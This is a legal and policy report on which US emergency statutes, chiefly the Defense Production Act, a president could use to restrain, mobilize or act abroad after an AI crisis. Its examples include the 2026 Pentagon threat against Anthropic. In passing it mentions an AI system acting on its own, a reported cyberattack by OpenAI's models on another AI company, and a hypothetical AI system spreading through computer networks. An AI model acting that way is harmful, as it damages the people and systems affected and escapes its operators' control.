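# Emergency powers a US president could use after an AI crisis

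## What emergency powers are and the three uses they could serve

Emergency powers are statutory authorities that let the president or a federal agency act quickly in a crisis, without new legislation and often without the usual procedure. The United States has well over a hundred of them. Congress wrote most of them for wars, epidemics, disasters and trade disputes, and some date from the age of radio. If an AI system caused a serious accident, or someone used one in a serious attack, a president would have to start with these laws because Congress would need time to pass a new one.

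Four statutes matter most for AI. The Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 lets the president direct private industry for national defense. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is the basis of most US sanctions. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) of 2018 governs exports of civilian technology with military uses through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president control or close communications facilities in war or emergency.

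The legal research institute LawAI surveyed these laws and others in *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, while President Biden's 2023 order on AI was in force. It counted the DPA, the export rules and IEEPA among the promising ones and Section 706 among the less promising. It concluded that existing law could not support a complete system for tracking and licensing advanced AI. But such a system would be permanent regulation, and a president facing a crisis may need only one order against one company to hold for a few weeks.

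### Why a president needs a statute

The Constitution gives Congress the power to make law and the president the duty to carry it out. As commander of the armed forces and head of the executive branch, the president can give orders to a general or a cabinet secretary, but not to the head of a private company. An executive order is an instruction to federal agencies, and it binds a company only where a statute or the Constitution gives it that force. The Supreme Court enforced this limit in 1952, when it struck down President Truman's wartime seizure of the steel mills. The government can also write conditions into its contracts or take its business elsewhere, but a company can decline the contract.

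A president can ask a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable AI models) to switch off a model. The right statute would let the president order the company to do so, and the company would risk penalties if it refused.

Congress passes such statutes in advance because it cannot count on acting quickly enough later. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, writes in *Emergency Powers* that their purpose is to increase executive power temporarily while a crisis moves too fast for Congress. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, defines emergencies as sudden, unexpected crises that require immediate action. Legislators can hardly describe an unexpected crisis in detail, so they tend to write broad laws and leave much of the judgment to the president. This is why a law from the Korean War can plausibly apply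 to a data center.

Critics of different politics agree that presidents can abuse broadly worded emergency statutes. In *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, Somin (2026) complains that presidents have often tried to turn these authorities into blank checks. Goitein goes further and accuses President Trump of claiming emergency powers that do not exist, sometimes by reading them into statutes that do not contain them. The Constitution also still applies in a crisis. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* explains that the Constitution has no provision for suspending any of its rules in an emergency, apart from the clause on habeas corpus, the right to challenge a detention in court. An AI company would still have the right to sue immediately after a disaster, and the exact wording of the statute would matter a great deal to its case.

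### How a president declares a national emergency

Many emergency powers become available only after the president declares a national emergency. Congress set the procedure for doing so in the *National Emergencies Act* (1976), which also ended, after two years, the powers agencies still held under older declarations.

The president first declares the emergency in a proclamation or an executive order. The Act does not define a national emergency or set a test that the facts must meet, so a president could easily declare one over AI. Trump declared one over energy supply on his first day back in office in January 2025, long before the war with Iran disrupted oil markets. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond 2026) treats this as the clearest case of a declaration that served ordinary policy.

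He must then name the statutory provisions that he or his officials will act under, and nobody may use the powers the declaration makes available until he does. A declaration of an "AI emergency" that cited no other law would change nothing for any company. The president can name the provisions in the declaration itself or in later executive orders, so the list can grow. After the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush declared an emergency on September 14, 2001, and issued a first order under it the same day. He added others that November and in December 2003, according to the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*.

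The president must send the proclamation to Congress immediately and publish it in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette. The same duties apply to any later order that names further statutes. The Act requires no congressional vote or waiting period, so a president with a prepared text could declare an emergency and name the statutes he would use in an afternoon.

Finally, an emergency ends on its anniversary unless the president renews it by publishing a notice and sending it to Congress within the ninety days before that date. While the emergency lasts, the president must also send Congress a report on spending for each six-month period. Congress can end an emergency by passing a joint resolution, though the president can veto it.

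Presidents usually renew national emergencies. In September 2026, Trump extended the emergency declared on September 14, 2001 for the 25th year in a row (Zhang 2026, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*). In November 2025, he renewed the emergency that President Carter had declared over Iran in November 1979. An emergency from 2000 about Russian uranium did expire in June 2013 because no renewal notice appeared, but President Obama had already declared a new one that protected the same property. Elena Chachko, writing in Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, counted 54 national emergencies in force, up from 30 in 2013. Controls that a president imposed after an AI accident could easily remain in force for decades.

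The Brennan Center's *A Guide to Emergency Powers and Their Use* (2018) lists 137 statutory powers that become available when the president declares a national emergency, plus 13 more that need a declaration by Congress. According to Diamond, nearly 100 provisions carry no meaningful condition beyond the declaration itself. Much of the list has little to do with software companies. One provision lets the Secretary of the Interior close Fort McHenry in Baltimore to visitors so that the military can use it. Another lets public vessels dump medical waste more than fifty nautical miles from shore, and a third lets the government suspend offshore drilling leases, with compensation. In an AI crisis, the declaration would matter mainly because it lets the president use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA).

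The president can use IEEPA only after declaring an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" whose source is wholly or in substantial part outside the United States. A hostile state's use of AI fits that description much better than an accident in a California laboratory would.

### Powers that need something less, or nothing

To use Section 706, the president must proclaim that one of the conditions in its text exists, such as war or a threat of war. The section does not require the foreign threat that IEEPA does. Some parts of the DPA also require a presidential finding. Under Title III, the government can offer subsidies, loans and purchase commitments to expand an industry only after the president determines, among other things, that the product is essential to national defense and that Title III is the most cost-effective and expedient way to meet the shortfall. LawAI notes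 that the president cannot delegate this decision.

The DPA does not fit neatly into one of these categories, because a declared emergency can remove some of the conditions in Title III. Trump used the energy emergency to obtain such a waiver, which Diamond points out requires only a declared national emergency. On April 20, 2026, Trump signed five determinations under section 303 of the DPA, and the Brennan Center lists all of them under the energy emergency.

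Export controls and most orders under the Defense Production Act (DPA) need neither an emergency declaration nor a special proclamation. The Commerce Department can require a license for an export at any time on grounds of national security or foreign policy. Title I of the DPA lets an agency issue a rated order, a contract or order that a company must perform ahead of its other business. The order must serve a national defense purpose, and Congress has repeatedly widened the definition of "national defense."

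Biden's 2023 executive order on AI relied on this kind of standing authority. It told the Commerce Department to collect reports from developers of powerful models on their training runs, security measures and safety test results. Its main legal basis appears to have been section 705 of the DPA, which lets the government gather information. Commerce was demanding reports by late January 2024, about three months after Biden signed the order. Some critics objected that AI was not a national emergency. LawAI considered that argument legally dubious, and with reason, since the trigger in the DPA is national defense, not a declared emergency.

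Standing powers, such as licensing rules that officials apply every working day, do not fit Somin's definition of emergency powers, which covers authorities reserved for extraordinary and unexpected crises. They still matter in a crisis because the president can act on them at once, and they are often better suited to this than emergency powers. For example, the Commerce Department can send a company an "is-informed" letter telling it that it now needs a license for a particular export, without first writing a general rule. The president does not have to defend the claim that an emergency exists, renew anything after a year or report spending to Congress under the 1976 Act.

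The history of export controls also shows that declaring an emergency can change little in practice. The statute behind the controls lapsed several times, and from 1983 onward presidents kept the rules in force by declaring national emergencies under the title "Continuation of Export Control Regulations." Presidents were still renewing the August 2001 declaration each year as of August 2025, although ECRA had given the rules a firm statutory basis in 2018. Exporters needed much the same licenses under the emergency as under the ordinary statute.

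### Restraint, mobilization and foreign action

After an AI crisis a president could want quite different things from these laws.

Restraint means using a power to make an American developer slow, limit, withdraw or stop an AI system. The government did this in 2026, when it temporarily banned one of the more advanced models from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (Boak, 2026) mentions both the ban and the Pentagon's attempt to label the company's models a security risk.

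Mobilization means using a power to direct, take or expand AI capacity for the government's purposes. Federal agencies did something similar during the COVID-19 pandemic, when they used the Defense Production Act (DPA) to make companies produce N95 masks and ventilators on the government's timetable. In an AI crisis, computing power might be scarce, and LawAI reports a suggestion that the government could use the same authority to get priority access to cloud computing.

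Foreign action means using a power to penalize foreign persons or states, or to cut them off from technology, money or markets. In August 2023 Biden declared a national emergency over American investment in sensitive technologies in "countries of concern," and Trump renewed it two years later. Biden's order restricts American investors, but its purpose is to keep their money and expertise away from a foreign rival.

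A single order can serve more than one of these purposes. An order forbidding a company to let foreigners use its model is formally foreign action. But if the company cannot separate its foreign users from its American ones, it may have to withdraw the model altogether, and the order then works as restraint. A power can also be strong for one purpose and nearly useless for another. During the pandemic, the government used its priority orders to get more of a product made, but that is little evidence of whether a court would let it use them to stop a product.

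### Four questions about every power

The trigger for an emergency power depends on the statute, which may require a declared emergency, a foreign threat, a war or only an official's judgment about national defense. After an AI incident, officials may not know for days whether the cause was a foreign attack, a criminal's misuse of a model or a system that acted on its own. If a power has a narrow trigger, the president may be unable to use it when he or she wants to.

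An emergency order could apply to others besides the AI developer. Cloud companies own many of the computers, network operators carry the traffic, and customers may run copies of the model themselves. Officials most need to locate the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. An order to the developer does not bind a foreign group that has already stolen a copy.

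Even when the trigger for an emergency power is met, the president can order only what that power authorizes. Trump had declared national emergencies and cited the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) when he imposed tariffs on most of the world, but the Supreme Court struck the tariffs down in February 2026 because IEEPA did not give him the power to impose them. Similarly, the authority to make a company serve the government first does not obviously include the authority to shut the company's services off.

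A president can usually sign an emergency order quickly, but officials may then have to write rules, identify the right companies and deliver orders that engineers can carry out. Biden's reporting requirement took about three months to reach developers. That is reasonable for a survey but far too slow for responding to an AI system that is spreading through computer networks.

### Trump's claim in September 2026

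The question of what existing law can do became public in the autumn of 2026. On September 12, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development, citing among other things a July cyberattack by OpenAI's models on another AI company. Elon Musk and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, publicly agreed. The next day Trump accepted that some regulation was necessary but offered no specifics, according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). "We can put guardrails, we can do this and that," he told reporters in Ireland.

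On Monday Trump took a firmer line, writing on social media that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT." *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe*, a Reuters story published by KSL, quotes him as adding: "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" He did not say which laws he meant. He also said that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things and would continue to do so. Vice President JD Vance told reporters the same day that AI companies begging for regulation looked to him "a little bit" like a Trojan horse, so the White House was in no hurry for new legislation.

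Trump's first claim depends on his second. A president, however strong or clever, can command a private company only if a law lets him. Criminal law is a poor substitute for that power, because prosecutors act after someone has broken the law, and an indictment does not shut down a model. The ban on Anthropic's model is better evidence for Trump, because it shows that the government could restrain at least one developer for a time. But the same tool might not work on a company that fought back in court, a model with no foreign users, or weights that had already left the country.

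Trump's statement therefore does not settle which existing laws would let a president stop an American developer, which would let him put the developer's models and computers to government use, and which he could use only against foreigners.

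## Ordering companies to serve the government under the Defense Production Act

Congress wrote the Defense Production Act (DPA) to make private industry work for the government, so it is the natural law to use for mobilization. The act had seven titles when it passed in 1950. In 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, Congress renewed three of them and let the others expire, including the powers to requisition property and to set prices and wages. Title I covers orders to companies, and Title III covers money for them. Title VII contains definitions and general provisions, including the power to demand information that Biden used for his 2023 reporting rule.

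The president can use Title I whenever he considers it "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense," and the Act defines national defense broadly. The current definition, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), includes homeland security, emergency preparedness, energy production, and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure. Congress's statement of policy in the U.S. Code (2023) also mentions "natural or man-caused disasters." If an AI system disabled hospitals or a power grid, the president could probably act under Title I before anyone knew the cause.

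### The powers in Title I

The main provision, section 101 (*Priority in contracts and orders*, 50 U.S.C. 4511), lets the president require a company to perform a government contract or order ahead of any other. To prevent companies from avoiding this duty by declining the contract, it also lets him require anyone he finds capable of the work to accept it. He can also allocate "materials, services, and facilities" in whatever manner and on whatever conditions he thinks necessary. Congress added "services" to the allocation clause in 1991, which makes it much easier to apply to cloud computing or to an AI model that customers use over the internet.

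The legal scholar Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that priority orders are the statute's most used power, and agencies regularly use them to buy software as well as hardware. The government has much less experience with the other powers, including allocation. It allocated aluminum and copper between military and civilian factories during the Korean War, and both Trump and Biden redirected medical supplies during the pandemic. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, has documented that presidents have otherwise barely used allocation since Korea. He describes its wording as the sort that executive branch lawyers "sneak into legislation when no one is watching." A president who relied on allocation in an AI crisis could cite very broad statutory text but very little precedent.

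Section 101 excludes employment contracts. The president could require a company to put government work ahead of its other orders, but could not use the section to make a particular engineer stay and do the work.

The section also requires the president to make two findings before he controls the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The first is that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense. The second is that the government cannot meet its needs any other way without disrupting normal distribution enough to cause appreciable hardship. Trump made these findings for ventilators, protective equipment and other health resources in March 2020. The Congressional Research Service describes them as a condition on Title I generally, but the text requires them only for controlling the general distribution of "any material" in the civilian market. Government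 lawyers could argue that computing time is a service and needs no such findings.

### How a company must answer a rated order

Presidents have delegated Title I authority over most industrial products to the Commerce Department, which lets other agencies place rated orders for approved programs. The Energy Department has that authority over energy, so an order for a data center's servers and an order for its electricity would come through different departments. Commerce's rules are in title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

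Every rated order carries one of two ratings, DO or DX. A DX order takes precedence over a DO order, and both take precedence over ordinary commercial orders, which are unrated. A rated order must also identify the program it supports and include an authorized signature, a statement that compliance is mandatory, and a specific delivery date rather than "as soon as possible."

A company normally has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. For emergency preparedness, the agency can shorten this to six hours if the hazard has occurred and twelve if it is imminent, so a company could have to answer on the first day of an AI incident.

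The company has to accept by default. It may not charge the government more than it charges for comparable unrated orders, or impose different terms. Section 700.13 of the rules lets it refuse in five cases:

- The buyer is unwilling or unable to meet the company's regularly established terms of sale or payment.
- The order is for an item the company does not supply or a service it does not perform.
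- The order is for something the company makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years.
- The buyer is someone other than the federal government and makes the item or performs the service itself.
- Acceptance would violate another rule or order that Commerce issued under the DPA or related statutes.

A frontier developer could cite the own-use exception for a model that only its own staff had ever used. It could not refuse an order or its delivery date because of conflicting work for unrated customers. If it could not meet the date for another reason, it would have to reject that date and offer the earliest one it could meet.

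These exceptions apply "unless otherwise directed by Commerce," so the department can remove them in a particular case. The company would then have to persuade a court that the statute itself did not authorize the order. Commerce could also issue an allocation order. In the same regulations, eCFR's *Mandatory acceptance of an allocation order* requires a company to comply with every such order it receives unless that section provides otherwise.

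Under section 103 of the Act, anyone who willfully disobeys a Title I order can be fined up to $10,000, imprisoned for up to a year, or both. The fine is trivial for a large AI company, but its executives would take possible prison time seriously. The government can also ask a court for an injunction.

Section 707 protects companies from liability for damages or penalties that result from complying with a DPA order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. This removes one of the main reasons a cautious general counsel might have to resist an order. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists the section among the few parts of the law that do not expire.

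### A rated order for computing power

Suppose a cloud company has 100,000 AI chips, with 90,000 rented to commercial customers and 10,000 idle. Attackers have used an AI system to break into hospital networks. The Department of Homeland Security wants 40,000 chips for 30 days so its own models can search hospital software for the flaws the attackers exploited.

The department sends a DO-rated emergency order that starts in two days and requires a reply within six hours. The company already rents out chips by the hour, so it cannot claim that it doesn't offer the service. If the department accepts the company's usual terms and price, the company has no obvious ground for refusing. The order is for 28.8 million chip-hours. If comparable customers pay $3 per chip-hour, the government would owe $86.4 million, which the department would need to have in its budget.

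The company would use its 10,000 idle chips first, because the rules require it to change its schedule only when it cannot otherwise meet the delivery date. It would then have to take 30,000 chips, a third of the rented total, from commercial customers. The rules rank rated orders against one another but do not specify which customers with unrated orders to interrupt. The company might choose those with the weakest contracts or the least urgent work. One of the interrupted customers could be a frontier developer in the middle of training a model.

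The displaced customers keep their contracts but have to wait. They cannot get the chips back by offering more money, and section 707 would give the company a strong defense if they sued over the delay. The Act does not compensate customers, so a startup that missed a product launch would probably bear the loss, apart from any refund its contract promised.

A customer using the chips to fill a defense contract could be much better protected. A company with a rated order must pass the rating on to its suppliers, and eCFR's *Extension of priority ratings* gives the example of a navigation system maker that buys semiconductors. If the cloud customer had rented its chips under a DO order, the cloud company could not accept Homeland Security's new DO order for dates that interfered with the existing one. Homeland Security would have to wait, obtain a DX rating or ask Commerce for a directive,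 which can override both DO and DX orders.

The same duty would help the cloud company get parts. If it needed more network switches to connect the 40,000 chips, it would place a rated order with the manufacturer, which would also have to answer within six hours.

The department could not lawfully use the order to get more chips than it needed or to get them earlier than necessary. It would be buying only computing time, and the company would still own and run the data center.

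### Paying for new chips, power and data centers

Priority orders only redistribute existing capacity. To expand it, the government would use Title III. Section 301 covers guarantees for private loans, such as a bank loan for a data center. Section 302 covers direct loans, such as one to a power company. Section 303 covers purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies, so the government could promise to buy the output of a new chip plant.

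The recipient must be a "domestic source." According to the Congressional Research Service, that covers American and Canadian businesses and, in some cases, British and Australian ones. The president could use the title to fund a chip factory in Arizona but not one in Taiwan.

The president must notify congressional committees before making or guaranteeing loans that add up to more than $50 million, and needs an act of Congress to spend more than that under section 303 on a single shortfall. But the president can waive these requirements during a national emergency, or when he determines that action is necessary to avert a shortfall that would severely impair national defense. After an AI disaster, a president could therefore remove most of the procedural obstacles by signing a waiver. Biden used the section 303 waiver in February 2023, and Trump used it for energy three years later.

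The president would still need money. Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for DPA activities since fiscal year 2020, including $10 billion for the pandemic. The Defense Department requested about $30.4 billion for fiscal year 2027. The Congressional Research Service's list of items in that request includes $6.8 billion for critical chemicals, $6.4 billion for strategic materials and $5.6 billion for missiles and munitions, but nothing for computing.

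The government has also used Title III to buy part of a company. In July 2025, MP Materials, which mines rare earth elements, announced that the Defense Department would buy $400 million of its preferred stock, enough to make the department its largest shareholder. The company's filings cite section 303, although that section does not mention equity. A president could offer an AI or chip company a similar deal, but the company would have to agree.

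Electricity may be the main constraint on new data centers, and Title I has a separate clause for energy. It lets the president prioritize equipment and services that would maximize domestic energy supplies, if he finds that they are scarce, critical and essential and that the work cannot reasonably go ahead without the order. Officials could use it to move a power plant ahead of other buyers waiting for turbines or transformers. But a new plant or chip factory takes years to build, so Title III would do little in the first weeks of a crisis.

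### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

The government came closest to using Title I against an AI developer in February 2026. The Pentagon had agreed to a contract with Anthropic that barred the use of its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum that required all the department's AI contracts to include "any lawful use" language within 180 days. Anthropic refused to drop its two restrictions.

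Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on Tuesday, February 24, and gave the company until Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. He warned that if it refused, he would invoke the DPA to compel Anthropic to provide its technology on those terms. Other leading AI companies had reportedly agreed to them for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had agreed for classified work, so Anthropic was isolated. On the day of the deadline, Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) described the Pentagon as about to take unprecedented steps that could start a massive legal fight with a $380 billion company.

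Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon dropped the threat without issuing a DPA order. It turned instead to a supply-chain risk designation, which excludes a supplier from certain federal contracts because it is found to endanger government systems. This was nearly the opposite of a DPA order, which the government would have had to defend by arguing that Claude was so important to national defense that it had to compel access. Before the deadline, Rozenshtein had pointed out that Hegseth was contradicting himself by calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk while threatening to force the company to provide its product.

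### Priority, unrestricted access and retraining

No court ruled on what Title I could have required of Anthropic. Rozenshtein argues that the answer depends on what the government demands, and he distinguishes three possibilities.

The government could demand priority access to the service Anthropic already sells, with the same model and usage policy as other customers. This authority is well established, and Anthropic was not disputing it.

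More likely, the Pentagon wanted Claude without the contractual restrictions. The government would argue that this is the same product, with the same model weights and capabilities, sold on different terms. It could point to the allocation clause, which lets the president set "such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Anthropic would reply that its usage policy is part of the service, and that it does not sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. Charlie Bullock, who has analyzed how the DPA applies to AI systems, thinks neither argument is a "slam dunk." Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation clause arguably favors the government.

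Anthropic has a better argument on this point under the regulations than under the statute. A company may refuse a buyer who will not meet its regularly established terms, and the rule against discrimination requires it only to treat the government as well as comparable customers. An agency that demands looser terms than any commercial customer gets is asking for better treatment than the rule requires. But Commerce could direct otherwise or use an allocation order, so the argument would work best against an ordinary rated order from the Pentagon.

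Finally, the government could demand that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove the safety restrictions built into the model. A retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government could argue that retraining falls under the Act's definition of "services", which includes development of a critical technology item. Baker notes that the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have taken the view that companies can be forced to accept contracts for things they do not ordinarily make. He is not convinced, because he thinks Congress would have needed to state such a power clearly, and it did not.

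His objection fits the major questions doctrine, under which courts want clear statutory text before accepting that Congress gave the executive a power of great economic or political importance. The government would answer that the DPA plainly authorizes compulsion, but that answer becomes less persuasive the further a demand goes beyond priority access to an existing product.

Rozenshtein compares forced retraining to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one of the government's requests, concluding that Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a procedural statute that fills gaps in other laws, so the government would start from a stronger position under the DPA. Anthropic would also have a First Amendment claim that the order compelled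 it to express values it rejects.

Bullock expects that a company that received such an order would comply under protest, because of the criminal penalties, and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which can sometimes come within days. The government would be able to use the model in the meantime. For a priority order, that would be a minor inconvenience to the company. If the order required retraining, engineers might produce a version of Claude without its restrictions before a judge ruled, and the company could not easily undo that if someone copied the weights.

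Baker observes that having this authority sometimes gives the government enough leverage to get a result without invoking the law. Anthropic's refusal shows that the threat does not always work, even on a company with government contracts to lose.

### Munitions, oil and Nvidia

On June 11, 2026, Trump invoked the DPA for other purposes, writing in a memorandum to Hegseth that "conditions exist which may pose a direct threat to the national defense," as The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains* reported. The war with Iran had strained reserves of munitions, including interceptor missiles, according to The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026). Trump's wording matches the finding that section 708 requires before the government brings companies together to make voluntary agreements. The memorandum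 therefore appears to have met a requirement for voluntary cooperation between manufacturers, so it is weak evidence of what the government could compel.

On October 22, Trump invoked the Defense Production Act for petroleum. EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026) reports that his memorandum authorized Hegseth to use purchasing and financial tools to expand oil exploration, production and refining, but named no projects. The administration said this would increase refining output and lower fuel prices. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026) reports that experts were skeptical. Title III provides these tools, so this episode did not test the power to compel companies either.

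In November, the Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang* relayed a *Washington Post* report that Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, had considered invoking the DPA to pressure the chipmaker Nvidia's board into rehiring Jensen Huang as chief executive. The law does not let a president choose a private company's executives. But an administration official told the *Washington Post* that the government could use it to make Nvidia shift production to less profitable military projects. A Pentagon official denied that the discussions took place and said that "no such proposal was made" by Hegseth, Feinberg or the under secretary. Huang got his job back after Trump and Vice President Vance became personally involved.

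If the report is accurate, officials saw Title I as a way to hurt a company until it gave them something else. The official's description is legally plausible up to a point, because Nvidia makes products the military could order. A court might be less receptive if the company could show that the government did not need the chips, since the rules forbid rated orders for more than the buyer needs.

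### How broad the law should be

Both parties have supported the DPA, and each has objected to how the other used it. Some members of Congress opposed Biden's use of Title III for clean energy, while others had complained that Trump was too slow to invoke the law during the pandemic. Grabow (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticizes presidents of both parties in *The Defense Production Act*, and argues that a wartime statute has become a general-purpose tool for subsidizing favored industries under an ever-expanding definition of national defense. In a recent example, the latest DPA money went to a pipeline that would carry natural gas from Pennsylvania to New York, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026).

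Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim made a narrower complaint during the Anthropic dispute. Warren said Congress had not passed the DPA to give Trump and Hegseth "tools to extort American companies," in a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). The senators warned that using the law this way would break the bipartisan consensus for a strong DPA and weaken the United States in competition with China.

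Warren supports a strong law. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on Bipartisan Reauthorization of Defense Production Act* (December 2025), she called it an important tool for bringing supply chains back to the United States and responding to emergencies. The best argument for broad wording is that nobody can list in advance what a crisis will make scarce. Biden used the law for fire hoses in 2021 and baby formula in 2022, and a law limited to the goods that mattered in 1950 would not cover computing power.

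The DPA Modernization Act of 2026, a House bill, would let the president use Title I's priority powers only to address a national emergency he had declared, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The bill would also remove the Title III waivers, keep government shareholdings under the DPA below 15 percent, and create a subcommittee on emerging technologies, including AI. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April. The new condition would have made Hegseth's threat harder to carry out, because Trump would have had to connect a dispute over contract terms to a declared emergency. It would do little to constrain the president after a real AI disaster, when he could easily justify declaring an emergency.

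### When the law expires

Most of the DPA is temporary, and Congress has renewed it at least 53 times since 1950. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026) shows that a stopgap spending law moved the expiry date from September 30 to December 11, 2026. Trump signed the law on September 2, a day after the House passed it 370–48, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). As of December 5, there was no sign that a further extension had become law.

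The House bill would extend the Act to September 30, 2031. In June, Representative Warren Davidson offered it as an amendment to the annual defense bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). Congress extended the Act through the previous year's defense bill, so this is a plausible route.

The law has lapsed before, from October 1990 to August 1991 and again from October to November 2025. If an AI crisis came during a lapse, the president could not issue new rated orders under the general Title I power, his best tool for getting computing capacity quickly. The liability protection and the provision on voluntary agreements would remain in force because they have no expiry date. So would the authority to give energy projects priority, which Congress protected from expiry in 1975. The president could therefore still use the DPA to get turbines delivered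 to a power plant first, but not to make a data center run a government AI job first.

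## Whether the Defense Production Act could slow or stop a developer

Opponents of Biden's 2023 order on AI argued that the Defense Production Act (DPA) is about production, not restriction. LawAI called that argument legally dubious and ranked the DPA first among existing laws that the government could use to oversee AI. No provision of the Act expressly allows the president to stop a company from making something dangerous. But he can control how companies use scarce resources, and under the Commerce Department's rules that can include ordering them to stop production.

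### Demanding information from developers

Section 705, in Title VII, lets the president obtain whatever information is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion," to enforce or administer the Act. Officials can make a company file reports and keep records, inspect its premises and property, and question its staff under oath, according to the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* (50 U.S.C. 4555). If a company ignores a subpoena, the government can ask a federal district court to order compliance, and the court can punish further refusal as contempt. Willful refusal is also a crime, with the same maximum penalties as disobeying a rated order.

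Before Biden, the Commerce Department had mostly used section 705 to survey industries that matter to defense. It last surveyed the AI sector in 1994. Biden's order demanded much more, requiring developers to report on an "ongoing basis," including on who owned and possessed the weights of their most powerful models and how they protected those weights. LawAI considered this an unusually aggressive peacetime use of section 705. When Congress renewed the Act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush objected that collecting such data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of business owners and workers. But in 2003 Congress amended the section to authorize studies of how well American industry can support national defense.

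Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025. That left section 705 unchanged, so a president could restore the reporting requirement with a new order. In a crisis, the president would probably start by subpoenaing a few companies, since the reports Biden required took about three months to begin.

Such reports would help most if the government already had them when the crisis began. If attackers used an AI model to break into hospital networks, officials would know whom to call and where to send an order, because the reports would show which companies had trained models capable of the attack, what the companies' testers had found, and who held copies of the weights.

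Section 705 would give officials little power to act on the information they collected. They might learn that a company kept its model weights on a poorly protected server, but they could not use the section to make the company move the weights, stop a training run or withdraw a model. They could demand the results of a safety test, but if the company had never run the test, it could argue that the power to obtain information does not include the power to order new research.

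Officials must also define an inquiry's scope and purpose in advance and make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. A developer that shared its test results with one agency could use the second condition to resist a demand from another. If a company asks for confidentiality, the government cannot disclose its information unless the president determines that secrecy is contrary to the interest of national defense. As a result, other developers might not learn of a flaw that their own models share.

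The text of section 705 preserves the subpoena power for two years after the Act lapses. But the Congressional Research Service does not list the section among those exempt from the expiry date, so a company subpoenaed during a lapse could challenge the subpoena.

### Whether AI reports serve the purposes of the Act

In *Executive Orders on AI*, a paper for the free-market Mercatus Center, Mehra (2025) argues that Biden went beyond what section 705 allows. The president can gather information only to enforce or administer the Act, and she reads the Act's purpose as ensuring that critical goods are available for national defense. Biden's order also cited fraud, discrimination and lost jobs, which have little to do with supply. She adds that AI was not in short supply, since the market generated more than $214 billion in revenue in the year after the order.

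Mehra relies on *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, in which a federal appeals court required a clear "nexus" between an order by President Clinton and the purposes of the procurement statute he had cited. She argues by analogy that an AI order under the DPA would have to address specific threats and tangible defense needs.

Mehra is right that section 705 ties the information to administering the Act. But the section does not mention scarcity, and the sentence Congress added in 2003 authorizes studies of industry's capabilities whether or not anything is running short. The Act's definition of national defense also includes protecting critical infrastructure, which the U.S. Code's *Definitions* extends to "cyber-based" systems. After an AI attack on hospitals, a subpoena about the model involved would probably pass Mehra's tests.

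She also accepts that courts would probably defer to an order requiring AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. She would even let the president require developers to evaluate and train their models to counter hostile uses of AI, which is a heavier burden than filing reports. She objects much more strongly to a permanent reporting system that the president justifies by general social harms.

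### The argument for restraint by allocation

Allocation could do what reporting cannot, because it controls the computing power that developers need. The argument for using it against a developer has three premises:

- Computing capacity is a material, a service or a facility.
- The president may allocate such things on conditions.
- Withholding computing capacity from a dangerous training run promotes the national defense.

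If all of these hold, the president could deny computing power to any developer that did not meet his safety conditions. According to LawAI, Commerce could reserve scarce AI chips for companies that met its licensing requirements, or order other companies to prioritize different work over developing dangerous models. LawAI calls this approach "unprecedentedly aggressive" and thinks it unlikely.

The Defense Production Act almost certainly covers computing capacity. Its definition of materials includes components and products, so it covers chips. Its definition of facilities includes buildings and services relating to their use, so it covers a data center and probably the computing time its owner rents out. A developer that owned its data center would be in the same position as one that rented.

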